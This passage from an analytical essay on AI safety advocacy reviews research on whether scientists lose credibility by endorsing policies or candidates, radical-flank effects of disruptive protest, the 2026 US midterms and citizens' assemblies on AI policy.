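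People found him about equally credible in five of the six versions. His credibility fell only when he called for nuclear plants, and no version changed their trust in climate scientists generally. Each group had about 206 people, so on the d scale from the climate experiments the 95% margin for comparing two groups was roughly:

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 206) = 0.19

A modest loss of credibility could have escaped notice, and one Facebook post is a much weaker test than years of campaigning. Still, if taking a position on policy ruined a scientist's reputation, the damage should have shown up in both policy versions, not only the one recommending nuclear power. Perhaps people objected to nuclear power, or were surprised to hear an environmental scientist recommend it.

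Endorsing a politician is riskier. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer Floyd Zhang ran a preregistered experiment with 4,260 Americans, some of whom read about the endorsement while the others read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement sharply reduced trust in *Nature* and also lowered trust in scientists generally. It also made them much less likely to request *Nature*'s articles when offered information on COVID-19. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, if at all, and reading about the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

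The two experiments suggest that an expert can safely campaign for a policy but not for a candidate. If she says Congress should require independent tests of AI models, a Republican can agree without opposing his party. If she tells him to vote for a Democrat, he has to vote against his party to follow her advice, and it is easier to decide that she was biased all along. American law similarly allows an ordinary charity to do some lobbying but not to support a candidate.

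Experts can ask for a policy without seeming to endorse a party only while both parties' voters can accept the policy. Once people associate a policy with one party, asking for it may sound like endorsing that party, as asking for a carbon tax now does to many Republicans. Support for AI safety rules still crosses party lines, so experts have some freedom to campaign for them without seeming partisan. Super PACs reduce that freedom faster than open letters do, because they spend their money on candidates, even when they back some from each party.

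People in most countries seem willing to hear scientists on policy. Viktoria Cologna and a large international team surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and published the results in 2025. They found that 83% wanted scientists to communicate with the public and 52% wanted them more involved in making policy. Only 23% thought scientists should not actively advocate specific policies. But only 42% believed that scientists pay attention to other people's views. Brian Wynne heard the Cumbrian sheep farmers complain that scientists did not listen to theirs.

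None of these studies was about AI researchers. The word "scientist" may make people think of a doctor or a university professor, whereas many of the best-known AI experts work for the companies they warn about. Engagious got a weak result when it tested Musk, Altman and Amodei as messengers, which suggests that this affects how the public responds. An employee who resigns before warning the public, as Jacob Coxon did, at least no longer draws a salary from the company.

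His resignation also seems to have made members of Congress more willing to listen. Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account of a meeting in Washington soon afterwards. Soares had arranged to see one member, and about six came with urgent questions. He used to struggle to get their attention. In this case public alarm helped the inside strategy, which Leicht had feared it would damage.

### When some activists go too far

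Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could make moderates look reasonable by comparison or make everyone in the movement look dangerous.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a more extreme group affects support for moderates in the same movement. They published two online experiments in 2022, one on animal rights and one on the climate, with 2,772 people in total. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of a second group. When that group used tactics such as destroying property, people identified more with the moderates and supported them more. Extreme demands without extreme tactics had no such effect.

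Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same thing after a real protest. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and much milder organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that month may have contributed. Most of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which favours a movement, although *Nature Sustainability* published the study after peer review in 2024.

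Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart. He doubts people could do so in AI safety, where research institutes and protest groups may share donors. His objection is good because Simpson's participants read about two clearly separate groups, and most people in Britain already knew Friends of the Earth. Few Americans could name a moderate AI safety organisation, so a disruptive protest might leave them with no moderate group to support instead. PauseAI seems aware of this problem. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes PauseAI's American branch as saying it has never worked with Stop AI, whose members block doors.

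Even if extreme protests help moderates, they may not help the cause. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found in earlier experiments that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that uses them. Violence can do far more damage. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5% and 7.9%, possibly enough to decide that year's presidential election.

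In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Quinnipiac polls in March and September gave similar results on whether AI does more harm than good, so the attack did not noticeably improve Americans' opinion of AI. The polls' question does not measure how the attack affected opinions of safety groups.

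### Did the election change anyone's mind?

The midterms don't seem to have changed either side's basic view. Two days after the vote, Kleinman (2026), head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, published a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) were more careful in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, they report that one super PAC favouring regulation won all six races it entered, but call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so the six wins are weak evidence that AI influenced the results.

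Leicht had already changed his position somewhat before the election. In 2025 he wanted donors to avoid movement-building. By the middle of 2026, in *The Flood*, he wanted them to fund many competing organisations for different kinds of voter, and told anyone who believed in groups calling for a pause to support them. He still opposed one big movement with one big budget, partly because opponents could easily target it. He had also told Transformer that he had no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

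The election result weakens his criticism of the groups that rejected the Trahan-Obernolte draft, which were betting that waiting would bring a better deal. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, although he denies that AI decided most people's votes. But the result also increases the danger of capture by one party. If only Democrats write the bill, Republicans will have an easy reason to oppose it, and Trump will have an easy reason to veto it.

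In Britain, ControlAI combines both approaches. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, describes how it advertises to the public, emails politicians it has never met and tells them plainly about extinction risk, although other specialists had advised it to talk about more immediate issues. Alfour reports that of more than 150 politicians it had briefed by February, 112 supported its campaign. These figures suggest that politicians can cope with the subject, but the campaign had not yet led to a law in Britain.

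### Asking a room of ordinary people

Experts can also bring their evidence to the public without leading a movement. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot to roughly match the population. The members question experts with different views, discuss what they have heard, and make recommendations. This resembles how Cambridge handled genetic engineering in 1976 and comes close to the public questioning that Habermas wanted. Organisers have used similar methods for AI several times.

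| Where | People | Subject | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 2023 | 11 | The government's AI safety summit and the events around it | No clear effect on policy |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | The EU's approach to AI | Nine messages to politicians |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 | Scam advertisements, many using AI-made fakes of famous people | A law on online advertising within months |
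| United States, 2023 | About 1,000 | Principles for Anthropic's chatbot | One new principle in a product |

The Belgian panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024. EU negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not influence the law that mattered most.

Taiwan's digital ministry invited people by text message to advise on a fraud problem it was already under pressure to solve. Participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share responsibility for losses. Parliament passed a law along those lines in July. The government might well have acted without the participants, but their involvement made it harder for the platforms to call the rules censorship.

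The American project was an online vote rather than a full assembly. Participants proposed and voted on rules for how a chatbot should behave, and about half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own list. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and found it about as capable as one trained on its own list, and somewhat less biased. Anthropic later chose one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, and added it to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

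A government's promise to listen is not enough to give a citizens' assembly influence. After the yellow vest protests, President Macron set up a climate assembly of 150 citizens and said he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected or weakened many of them. The assembly's members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more influence because a referendum followed in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban.

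An assembly on AI would probably be most useful on a question that evaluators can't answer. METR can estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but it has no special authority to say how fast is too fast. A hundred people chosen by lot could hear from METR, the company and its critics, then recommend where the limit should be and who should enforce it. Legislators could still ignore them, so someone outside the assembly would have to campaign for its recommendations.
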